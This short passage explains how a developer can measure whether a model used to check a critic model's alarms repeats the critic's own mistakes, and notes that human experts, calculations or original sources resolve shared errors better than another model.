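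A developer can measure how often a checker shares the critic's mistakes by collecting alarms that experts have labeled correct or false, running each possible checker on them, and counting how many of each kind it dismisses. The set should include false alarms that the critic repeats in every run, because voting can't remove them. If a second model also confirms these alarms, a calculation, the original source or a human expert is more likely to resolve them than a third model.
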